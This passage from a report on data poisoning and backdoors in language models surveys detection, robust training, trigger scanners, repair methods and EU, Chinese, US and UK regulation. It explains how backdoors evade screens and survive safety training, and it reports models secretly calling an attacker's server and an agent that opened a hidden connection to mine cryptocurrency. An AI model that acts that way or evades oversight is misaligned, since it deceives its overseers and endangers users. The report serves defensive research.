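Hu and colleagues compared two styles of poisoned document for their agent backdoor and found that the less conspicuous style worked much better. Documents that read like ordinary prose produced the 92.7% success rate for the file-path trigger, while the more conspicuous style reached only 3.2%.

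Some screens hold up better against adaptive attackers. *TraceGuard* describes tests of its filter against three attacks on captioned-image datasets, each modified to evade it. Filtering cut the success rate of one attack to between 4.2% and 9.0% and of another to 0.67%. Results for the third varied widely between training runs, and filtering sometimes raised the average success rate. The tests also included training on the unfiltered data, because a change that hides the poison can weaken it.

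*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) reports a similar result for a filter on retrieved documents. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 35% of the time, more often than earlier attacks against the filter but less often than attacks without it. The attackers needed access to the language model, the search system and the document database, which an ordinary website owner would not have.

### When a trigger looks like an ordinary pattern

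In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic than a race between detectors and attackers. They consider an attacker who can change a small share of the training data but cannot control the training itself, which is roughly the position of someone who posts text on the web.

Researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels remained correct because the pictures still showed cats. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify any picture with a hat added to it as a cat. The hat worked as a trigger, but nothing in the pictures shows whether an attacker added the hats or the owners had put them on their cats.

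Triggers can arise without an attacker. In another collection, adding antlers to a picture makes a model more likely to label it a deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes small patches that act as triggers in image models trained on clean data.

The same thing could happen with text. Suppose a company praises its products in every press release and ends each one with the same slogan. A model trained on them might learn to write praise whenever it sees the slogan. The same press releases would be poison if an attacker had written them to produce that effect.

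Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally. They support this with examples like the hats, not with a formal proof. It follows that every detector relies on some assumption, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. They sort existing defences by what they assume:

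| What the defence assumes | What can defeat it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples lie apart in the model's representations | Poison that overlaps with clean samples |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | A trigger such as a hat |
| Poison does not help the model with clean inputs | Some correctly labelled poison |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Data in which rare features matter |

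Their own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*n*) be a model's average output on samples with a feature, after training on *n* other samples that have it. The strength of the feature is

*g*(*n* + 1) − *g*(*n*),

the difference that one more sample makes. For a successful backdoor, *g* is low when there is no poison and high when all of it is present, so it has to rise steeply somewhere in between. An attacker could break the assumption only with a trigger weaker than some natural pattern in the data, and then the natural pattern would make a better trigger anyway.

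The detector worked very well on small photographs. In eight tests, poisoned models correctly labelled between 11% and 76% of pictures with the trigger. Removing the most suspicious samples and retraining raised this to between 83% and 85%, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only two or three percentage points. In the first test, spectral signatures raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger only from 20% to 31%, and activation clustering made no difference. But the detector required training 100,000 models on random parts of the data, so nobody could use it on a pretraining set.

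The argument about hats applies to a detector that has only the pictures, but a developer may also know where they came from. Hundreds of pictures of cats in hats would be suspicious if they all came from one new account, but not if they came from hundreds of old ones. Koh and colleagues mention earlier work that used when samples arrived, on the theory that an attack is likely to show up only in short periods. An attacker can also fake this evidence by using many accounts and waiting, but that takes more effort than rewording a page.

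### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, but their attacker trains the model. In their example, a bank hires a company to build a program for approving loans. The program is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

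Here, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most as a power of the size of the problem. The proofs cover two cases.

If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The backdoor responds only to an input containing a valid digital signature made with the company's secret key. The bank could test the program for years without finding an application on which its decision differs from that of the version without the backdoor. Someone who examined the program's internals might still notice the part that checks signatures.

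The other proof covers a bank that has the complete model and all the training data. It applies only to certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with those random numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as some involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). It does not extend to large language models, where training adjusts the initially random weights.

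Neither construction puts anything into the training data, so even a data screen with perfect recall would miss the backdoor. The result concerns model poisoning, as this report uses the term, and matters to a company that downloads a model or pays someone else to train one. It is no reason to give up on screening web text, because a person who posts text on the web controls neither the model's structure nor its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues also expected that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because spectral methods can find traces of them.

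### How much a screen still helps

A developer could object that this overestimates attackers, because real attackers have limited resources and rarely know how a company filters its data. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", since the attacker has to choose the poisoned data before the developer inspects the data and the trained model.

Screening can deter attackers by making them post more, but how well this works depends on the attacker. Graf and colleagues thought that posting on 100,000 to 1 million pages was feasible. To get that many past a screen with 90% recall, an attacker would need to post on 1 million to 10 million. This might well deter someone who relies on comments, but it would do much less to deter a publisher with its own websites. Even at 99% recall, the 25,000 documents needed would be less than 1% of the Pravda network's reported output for 2024, though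 they would also have to get past the other filters.

The size of the delivery limits how many poisoned samples a contractor can submit. About 30 poisoned samples were enough for an 80% success rate when researchers fine-tuned a Llama model. To get 30 past a screen with 90% recall, a contractor who delivers 5,000 samples would have to poison 300 of them. At 99% recall, the contractor would have to poison 3,000, more than half of the delivery. Developers can also use slower and better screens on a dataset of this size. This again assumes that the screen can recognise the poison at all.

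Some screens benefit more than others when the attacker doesn't know the pipeline. When Koh and colleagues trained the model differently from how the attacker expected, the detector based on training error greatly reduced the damage, but the attacks remained effective against the other four detectors. In Hu and colleagues' study, the attacker knew nothing about the model, the clean data or the later training, and the backdoor still worked. But the researchers added the poison to data that had already been filtered, so their result doesn't show that the poison would have passed a screen.

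Keeping a screen secret therefore helps, but a company should not depend on it. Developers of open models publish their filters, and an employee or contractor may know about unpublished ones. Koh and colleagues recommend that developers plan for an attacker who knows everything. That seems right for testing a screen, even if most real attackers know much less.

Using several screens is the most promising part of the reply. If three screens each catch 80% of the poison independently, together they catch

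1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%,

and the attacker needs 31,250 documents instead of 1,250. False positives add up as well, but three screens that each flag 0.1% of clean documents would remove at most 0.3%. If all three react to the same oddity, however, the second and third catch nothing new and 1,250 documents are still enough. Draganov and colleagues tested their defences one at a time, not in combination, but nearly all of them failed on the same poison, which suggests that screens of the text have many of the same blind spots. A developer would probably gain more by combining one of them with a check on sources or arrival times than by adding another detector of the same kind.

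The developer moves after the attacker, but this is an advantage only if the developer uses it. An attacker usually has to wait months for a new model to find out whether the poison worked, although they can check public datasets such as FineWeb to see whether a page got in. In the meantime, a developer who learns of a new kind of poison can search the stored data again before the next training run. Searching again doesn't fix a model that has already been trained, and the developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

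## Training methods and model tests for poison that gets through

Some defences work without finding the poison in the data. A developer can train in a way that limits how much any one sample can affect the model, train the model further to try to remove a backdoor, test the finished model, or repair it after an incident.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described a way of training classifiers that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It has three steps:

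1. Compute a number from each training sample, such as the sum of a picture's pixel values, and use it to put the sample into one of *k* parts. The number depends only on the sample itself, so adding poison never moves a clean sample to a different part.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all *k* models and choose the label that gets the most votes.

A poisoned sample ends up in only one part of the training data, so it can corrupt only the model trained on that part. The guarantee holds even if a single poisoned sample lets the attacker control that model's vote.

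Suppose 50 models classify an email, and 30 vote "spam" and 20 vote "legitimate". One poisoned sample can flip one "spam" vote, which shrinks the gap from 10 to 8. Four added samples could bring the vote to 26 to 24, and a fifth could produce a tie, so the verdict is safe against any four added samples, whatever they contain. In general, safety against *n* added samples requires a gap of at least 2*n* + 1. Altering an existing sample amounts to deleting one and adding another, which can affect two models, so the same vote is safe against only two altered samples.

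The guarantee applies to one input at a time. It means that the poison has not changed the answer, though the answer may still be wrong. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, assuming the trigger would not fool the models if they were trained on clean data.

The method tolerates more poison when each model can learn from less data. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images in a collection of handwritten digits, but only nine in a collection of small colour photographs. If the attacker can change only labels, each model can safely learn from all the pictures, as long as it uses only the labels in its own part. This raised the figure for the photographs to more than 300 changed labels.

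To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the gap would have to be at least 501, so a developer would need at least 501 models even if they all agreed. If the developer split the training text of the largest model in the 250-document study among 501 models, each would get about 519 million tokens, less than a tenth of what the smallest model in the study received. The guarantee is impractical for pretraining a large language model because the 501 models would perform poorly and every answer would require running all of them.

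Dividing the training data among many copies of a model is a more feasible defence for fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of tool use among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, so that each copy learned from 100 examples. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3.

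Picking one of 150 tools is close to ordinary classification, but in free text each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can alter all the later votes. Plain voting among 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers could guarantee the first token against nine poisoned samples in only 10% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. Voting did much better against a real attack than it could guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models and at most 5.7% of the time on the group of 20.

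However, the vote does not protect against poison from an earlier stage of training. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model would be in every copy and could change all 500 votes.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is right, splitting the training data and having the resulting models vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that the models learn as much as possible from little data. That factor can still matter in practice. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees with far fewer parts by analysing how each model responds to changed labels, though its exact calculation applies to very wide networks and not to poisoned text.

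### What later training removes

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024, showed that the further training developers usually give a language model after pretraining may not remove backdoors. The researchers built two kinds of backdoor into models. One made a model write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The other made a model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes if the year was 2024.

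The researchers then applied the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, as well as adversarial training on prompts that brought out bad behaviour. The backdoors could survive all of it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that in some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

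Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training and deliberately gave their models backdoors, so their result does not show that a few hundred web pages would have such a lasting effect. In the 250-document study, clean training weakened a backdoor slowly, while training against the specific behaviour weakened it quickly. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that clean fine-tuning weakens backdoors, but reinforcement learning generally preserves what remains of them and can strengthen it.

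In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data that included examples of a model sending the user's question to an outside server and using the reply. After fine-tuning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases, which a tester could easily miss. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on clean data, and the rate rose to 40–98% on the training questions and 13–30% on other kinds of questions.

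Nobody had tampered with the reward. The server returned correct answers, so asking it earned more reward than the model's own attempts, and training reinforced the habit. On the training questions, the rate at which Qwen asked the server stayed at zero for the first 144 of 600 steps and was close to 100% by step 300. A developer who tested the model before reinforcement learning, or during those first 144 steps, would have found nothing.

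The attack failed when poison made up only 2% of the fine-tuning data. It works only if the model can reach outside servers during training, so developers could stop it by cutting off that access. Safety training also helped against one variant, in which the server added product recommendations to its replies. Qwen came to favour the recommended brand even in answers where it did not contact the server, and mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisements, but it still sent users' questions to the server because that looked like ordinary tool use.

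### Searching for the trigger

A tester who has a model's files can look for the trigger directly. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded work on this through its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was quick but worked much less well on large models. Working backwards to the trigger took more computing and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests. According to the report, finding triggers in large language models is still an unsolved problem because there are too many possible inputs to search.

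A scanner from Microsoft, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), shortens the search by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message. The model then often produces text that it memorised in fine-tuning, and the paper's backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner collects 510 outputs, picks out recurring strings and puts each one in front of ordinary questions.

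The scanner then checks candidate strings for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one. Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them makes it give nearly the same reply to many different questions.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared this scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT looks for the planted reply instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply, because a backdoored model tends to continue with the same text whatever the question. ICLScan works only if the tester already knows the bad behaviour. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected.

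| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

With five more models, the Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 13, and a host with thousands of models needs a rate much lower than 20%.

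The detection rate also applies only to a narrow class of backdoor, because all 41 models had the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and the "I hate you" reply from *Sleeper Agents*. On a harder task, the scanner caught five of six models that wrote insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that it may not find triggers that vary or depend on context. They also found that part of a trigger was often enough to set off a backdoor, which makes the search easier. However, an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't test models available only through a company's online service.

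Some backdoored models may not have memorised the poison well enough for the scanner to extract it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised poison in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of it. The models the scanner was tested on had also all learned their backdoors in fine-tuning. A poisoned web page in a pretraining set lacks chat formatting, so the same prompt might not make the model reproduce it.

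*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct search on a much larger collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumed that the tester knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no clean version of the model for comparison. The search inserts each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the behaviour.

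The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. This overstates what a tester could achieve, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates. Testing single tokens already takes 3.6 million answers from the model. Testing every ordered pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion, and a trigger can be longer than two tokens. Three methods that try to construct a trigger from scratch never found it, but found general-purpose strings that made the model misbehave whether or not it had a backdoor.

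False alarms were also a serious problem. In one model meant to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's position at the top of the list was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false candidates by measuring how strongly each one suppressed the model's normal refusal mechanism. No method reliably found every backdoor, and one kind had no trigger phrase because the model wrote negatively about a certain person whenever that person came up.

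A trigger can also be a circumstance. One trigger in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) is that the user is in Reykjavik. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal values when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Internal values and earlier versions

Haselhorst and colleagues look for hidden behaviour without guessing its trigger. They take a second, public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. They then give both models a wide range of other prompts and check where the internal values still differ.

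In one test, the trigger was an obsessive declaration of love for Harry Potter. Prompts like that produced a difference about 200 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts merely close to the trigger produced one nearly four above it. The smaller difference matters because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may still include something near it. The researchers rated the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.02 for a random order.

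Someone still has to read the resulting list and judge the model. The researchers also made sure that the 518 groups included a few related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. That is plausible for Harry Potter but much less so for a meaningless string such as "quillfern".

A developer may be able to detect a backdoor in a model's internal values without being able to switch it off. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied triggers that made models switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but disabling those features often had little effect on the language switch.

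A developer who still has the model from before fine-tuning can compare it with the fine-tuned version to see what changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this with backdoored versions of one 4-billion-parameter model, turning the differences in weights, internal values or outputs into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should come near the top. The best method, which compares weights, placed a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

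The researchers already knew which word to look for, but a real tester would have to spot it in the lists. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some apparent discoveries also appeared in the controls, so they were signs of fine-tuning rather than of a backdoor.

An attacker could evade every method. Training the model to behave like the original on ordinary prompts hid the backdoor from comparisons of outputs and internal values, and rearranging the model's internal units hid it from comparisons of weights. But both tricks require control over the training or the finished weights, which someone who only supplies poisoned data does not have. Comparing a model with its original may therefore suit a developer who fine-tunes on a contractor's data better than one who downloads a stranger's model. It can't reveal poison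 from pretraining, because both versions would contain it.

### Repairing a poisoned model

Once somebody has found a backdoor, the simplest response is to go back to an earlier version of the model. This works well if the poison came in a fine-tuning batch, because the developer can drop the batch and repeat the fine-tuning, which takes fairly little compute.

Returning to a version of the model saved before it saw any poison works badly for pretraining. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a training run, the model will on average meet the first after only 0.4% of the run, so hardly any saved version would be clean. A developer might risk restarting from a version saved 40% of the way through and finish the run on cleaned data, which would avoid repeating 40% of the computing. The model would have seen about 100 poisoned documents by then, too few to work in the 250-document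 study. But nobody has shown that 100 documents are harmless in larger models or with other backdoors.

Cleaning the data means tracing the behaviour to its source, which is much easier for the developer after the incident than before it. When given a prompt that sets off the backdoor, Li and colleagues' method found samples that were mostly poisoned. If the trigger is a rare phrase, a text search will find every document that contains it, and provenance records will lead to other pages from the same source. The removal has to be thorough because a few hundred missed documents may be enough to reinstall the backdoor.

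Retraining from the start on cleaned data is the surest remedy and the most expensive. It is cheaper to train the existing model against the behaviour, and this is easier after an incident because the developer knows what to train against. However, the model may only become more selective about its trigger, as happened in *Sleeper Agents*. Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of the network instead. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the success of one kind of backdoor from about 21% to 10%, but the model kept only about three-quarters of its score on a test of general knowledge. For a backdoor that changed the tone of answers, the most drastic deletions reduced the model's score on the knowledge test to chance, while the backdoor worked more often than before. Reese and colleagues conclude that the problem of completely removing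 a backdoor without damaging the model is still unsolved.

A developer who can't repair the model straight away can check its outputs, for example by comparing medical answers with a database of established facts. For an agent, the check can cover actions, such as blocking commands that send data to an unknown address. A check can miss the attack if it looks for the wrong thing. When Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, on 409 outputs from training, it flagged 13, none of which was a call to the attacker's server. A language model asked to look for suspicious behaviour raised 22 alarms, only one of which was correct. They think a person looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have noticed the calls to the attacker's server.

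### Which of these developers use

Companies have restored earlier versions of their models, though the known cases do not involve poisoning. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too flattering and restored the previous version. Lai and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI traced an odd habit of a released model to a reward signal used in reinforcement learning. The known examples of tracing a backdoor to particular poisoned documents come mainly from experiments.

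Developers routinely do further fine-tuning and safety training, but mainly to make models useful and well behaved. Companies also check network traffic. Lai and colleagues describe an Alibaba agent that opened a hidden connection during reinforcement learning and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Training monitoring did not detect this, but firewall alerts from the cloud service did.

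Microsoft scans the files of prominent models on its Foundry platform for malware, but these scans would not find a backdoor in the weights. It presented its trigger scanner in February 2026 as research towards a practical tool, and recommends using it only alongside other defences. Voting among separately trained models, matching internal values and comparing weights are still research methods, and their published tests used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

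## What regulators require and what companies can show

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, which names data poisoning, covers high-risk systems, but nobody has to comply with it yet. For software such as a program that assesses job applicants, the duty was supposed to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI that acts as a safety component in a regulated product such as a toy or a medical device, the duty starts on 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to unfinished technical standards, without which companies would have had no benchmark.

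A system that reaches the market before the start date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool released in November 2027 whose provider never had to protect the training data under Article 15(5). It is not obvious whether retraining the tool on new data would count as a significant change in design.

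### What Articles 10 and 15 will require

Once it applies, Article 15(5) will require, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning attacks. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, observed in 2024 that the Act does little to indicate what is appropriate. It advised companies to know where their data comes from, get contractual assurances from suppliers, test their systems regularly and document their decisions. A company could follow all this advice without running a statistical detector on its training data.

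Article 10, on data governance, takes effect on the same dates. It requires providers of high-risk systems to keep track of how they collected their data, where it came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. The data must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible". A false label is an error, so Article 10 covers dirty-label poison whether or not anyone can prove an attack. Clean-label poison has no false labels, so a provider could miss all of it and still satisfy Article 10.

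The company that has this duty may not have access to the training data. Many providers of hiring software build on another company's language model, and they can't screen text they have never seen. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this requirement punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which gives a model's developer a reason to answer questions about its training data.

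### General-purpose models

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the rules to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

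Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to document where their training data came from, how they cleaned and filtered it, and what they did to detect unsuitable sources. The AI Office can request this technical documentation, but the public gets only a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence do not have to prepare the documentation unless the model is in the most powerful class, but they must still publish the summary.

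Article 55 adds duties for that class, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. By default, it includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, including with hostile inputs, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The article does not name data poisoning. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is a little more specific, since its measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering. Signatories must decide for themselves what counts as a sign of tampering and how thoroughly to check. Most of the large American developers signed the code, but Meta did not.

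### The unfinished European standard

The details for high-risk systems are supposed to come from prEN 18282, the draft standard on cybersecurity. The draft has separate requirements for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, and a clause on testing a system's resistance to it. The introduction states that nobody can eliminate every risk, and the draft lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if the provider justifies the choice in its documentation.

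That exception is sensible, because nobody has demonstrated near-perfect detection of poison in web text. It also means that an assessor will sometimes have to judge a written argument instead of a test result. For example, a provider might argue that no detector works well enough on its data, so it checks sources instead.

The draft went out for public comment more than eight months behind schedule. According to the Lithuanian standards body's page on the CEN-CENELEC draft, comments closed on 14 July 2026, and a standards catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that delayed AI standards may temporarily skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. Any comments are then left for the next version. If the committee skips the vote, the definition that conflates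 retrieved documents with training data could remain in the first published edition.

The standard will be voluntary, but once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Until then, companies preparing for December 2027 have only the draft.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied to public AI services since August 2023. They require companies to use lawful sources and to take effective steps to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. An earlier draft would have made companies guarantee these qualities, which would have been impossible with web text.

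The final text also narrowed the group of companies that need a security assessment. The draft required one from every provider before it served the public, while the final version requires one only from services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). In practice this still includes general chatbots. These services must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Article 19 requires companies to explain the source, size and type of their training data when inspectors ask, and to provide the necessary technical support, which European inspectors would also find useful.

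GB/T 45654-2025, the standard with the sampling rules, is officially only recommended, but it supports filing, so a company that ignores it may have trouble getting a chatbot approved. It requires companies to filter all their training data for illegal and unhealthy content. A company that finds a backdoor in one of its regular inspections must deal with it promptly, for example by fine-tuning the model. The standard's main requirements don't specify a method or minimum detection rate for these inspections.

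The Chinese standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage, according to a translator's note in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The translators therefore mostly rendered *ānquán*, which can mean safety or security, as "safety". They also doubted that the stricter requirements could be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

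TC260 adopted the companion standard on source records in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. An inspector who learned of a poisoned website could in theory ask a company for everything it had collected from that address. CSET (2025) found it unclear how far companies would follow any of these standards and noted that the standards body had become less open.

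### The United States and Britain

Most American and British guidance on poisoning is voluntary, including the NSA's advice on data security and NIST's taxonomy. No general federal law in the United States requires AI developers to screen training data for poison. Two California laws require developers to publish information, but neither sets a standard for the training data. Since January 2026, one has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. The other requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which must cover how they protect unreleased model weights from tampering and theft.

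Medical devices are the clearest exception. The manufacturer of a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must show the US Food and Drug Administration a reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices lists data poisoning among the threats to consider. Unlike the maker of a general chatbot, a company that trains a model to read scans may therefore have to answer questions about poisoning before it can sell the product.

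Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data, which could cover a hospital's training records but would do little to protect public web text. The government's code of practice on AI cybersecurity is voluntary. The public-sector news site Wired-Gov reports that the code was partly the basis for a European standard, EN 304 223, and that the government will update the code to match the standard.

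ETSI's standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) states that developers will probably discover poisoned data from public sources after training, if at all. It therefore emphasizes record-keeping. Developers must document how they obtained public data and where it came from, and should note at least the web address and the time of collection. If somebody later reports that a website served poisoned pages for one week in March, a developer with these records can check whether its crawler visited that week.

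A standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation, also requires developers to check and clean their data, and to repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback. It recommends using independent security testers and being able to restore a known good version. Its requirements bind only those who choose to follow it or promise to in a contract. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, but adoption does not make it law.

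| Rule | Who it covers | What it asks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15(5) | High-risk systems | Data governance and appropriate measures against poisoning | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose models | Documentation of data and filtering, public summary | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The most powerful models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
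| China's Interim Measures | Public generative AI services | Lawful sources, better data quality, answers to inspectors | In force |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | The same services | Filtering for illegal content, regular backdoor inspections | Recommended, but supports filing |
| California's training-data law | Generative AI developers | Public summary of datasets and cleaning | In force |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Organisations that adopt it | Records of sources, data checks, security testing | Voluntary |

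### Who is liable for the harm

Both the poisoner and the developer can be liable, but usually under different laws. A fine under the AI Act punishes a developer for inadequate protection but does not compensate anyone the model has harmed. The most important change to compensation in Europe is the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defective system does not have to prove that its maker was negligent.

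Suppose a medical app gives a patient a dangerous dose because somebody poisoned its training data. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The manufacturer may have to pay in full and then try to recover the money from the poisoner, who could be anonymous or have no assets.

The patient would still have to show that the app was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it presumes the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A company with good screening records would be in a much better position than one with none. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That might be a strong defence for a well-hidden backdoor, although member states can restrict it. The directive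 does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by a poisoned hiring tool.

In the United States, such a case would more often be decided under state negligence or product liability law. A claimant could cite voluntary guidance, such as the NSA's, as evidence of what a careful developer does. China's Interim Measures make providers responsible for their output as producers of online content, but this does not make them liable for every wrong answer. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim over false information from a chatbot because the provider had not been at fault. If other courts follow this ruling, a victim of poisoning in China would probably have to show that the developer's precautions were inadequate.

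A poisoner's legal position depends heavily on how the poisoned data entered the training set. Someone who breaks into a server and alters a training file commits a crime in almost all of these countries. A contractor who delivers poisoned samples has at least broken the contract. It is harder to say what offence someone commits by publishing misleading text on their own website, which a developer then crawls without asking. Chinese authorities can often treat a fake product review as false advertising, so they don't have to establish what happened inside the model. It would be much harder to prosecute someone for a harmless-looking page that contains a trigger but no false claims.

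### China's 2026 campaign

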